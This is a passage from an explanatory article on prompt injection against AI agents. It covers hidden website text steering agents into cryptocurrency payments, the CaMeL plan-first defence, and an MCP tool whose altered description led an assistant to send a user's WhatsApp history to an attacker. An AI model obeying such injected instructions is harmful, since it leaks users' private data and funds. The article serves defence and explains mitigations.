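Attackers have also started to target agents outside tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Gray Swan's competition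 had run six times by August, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

### Fixing the plan before reading

A stricter design has the model choose its tool calls before it reads anything a stranger could have written. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works this way. The model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and ordinary code runs it. For the request about Jane, the plan might be:

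1. Find Jane in the address book.
2. List the events from Thursday to the end of next week, and pick Thursday's event with Jane as a guest.
3. Find the first free slot next week.
4. Move the event there.
5. Email Jane the new time, with the title of any event that clashed with the old one.

Step 2 still returns the stranger's invitation, but the plan has no step for emailing strangers, and text that arrives later can't add one. This guarantees which calls run, but not what they contain. For example, if the invitation clashed with the review, its title could end up in the email to Jane as the reason for the move.

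CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before every tool call. A rule could then keep text from a stranger's invitation out of an outgoing email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that either allows email or blocks it. If the sandbox allows email, an injection can still send out private data in a plausible message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that is too strict would block emails the user wants to send.

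The main drawback is that the agent can't change course based on what it reads. The model has to anticipate, before it sees the board meeting, that a clash might be the reason for the move. If the calendar showed that Jane was away all next week, the program could only stop or ask, unless the plan already covered that case. And the model can't plan for a request like "Do what Jane asks in her email" until it has read the email. In the strictest version, the model in effect writes a new automation for each request. It can handle requests that no developer foresaw, but each run follows fixed steps, as in ordinary software.

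Developers can build such a design into a product, but Willison notes that it doesn't help users who combine tools themselves. He advises them to avoid the three-part combination altogether.

### Instructions hidden in a tool

A tool's own definition, which the model reads before it calls anything, can also contain an injection. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an MCP server that offered a random fact each day, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). After the user had connected both this server and a legitimate one for WhatsApp, the fact tool's description changed to include instructions for using WhatsApp, and the assistant sent the user's message history to an attacker's number.

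The malicious tool's description was enough to change how the model used a trusted tool, so the agent never had to call the malicious one. Approving tools by name would not have helped, since the user had already approved WhatsApp. A preview showing the recipient's number and the full message might have revealed the attack to a user who read it carefully.

The demonstration also shows that a one-time review can't catch later changes. Google reviews connected apps before developers can publish them, but a reviewer who saw the fact tool on its first day would have found a harmless description. To catch the change, a directory or product must keep a copy of the approved definition and compare it with the current one each time the assistant loads the tool. Ordinary code can do this reliably and disable a changed tool until someone reviews it.

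This check would delay useful changes too, and asking users to approve every small correction to a description would add to approval fatigue. A directory could review the changes instead, though updates would be slower. But an outside service also controls what its server returns. Those results can change while the definition stays the same, so even a tool that has passed review can bring a stranger's instructions into the conversation.
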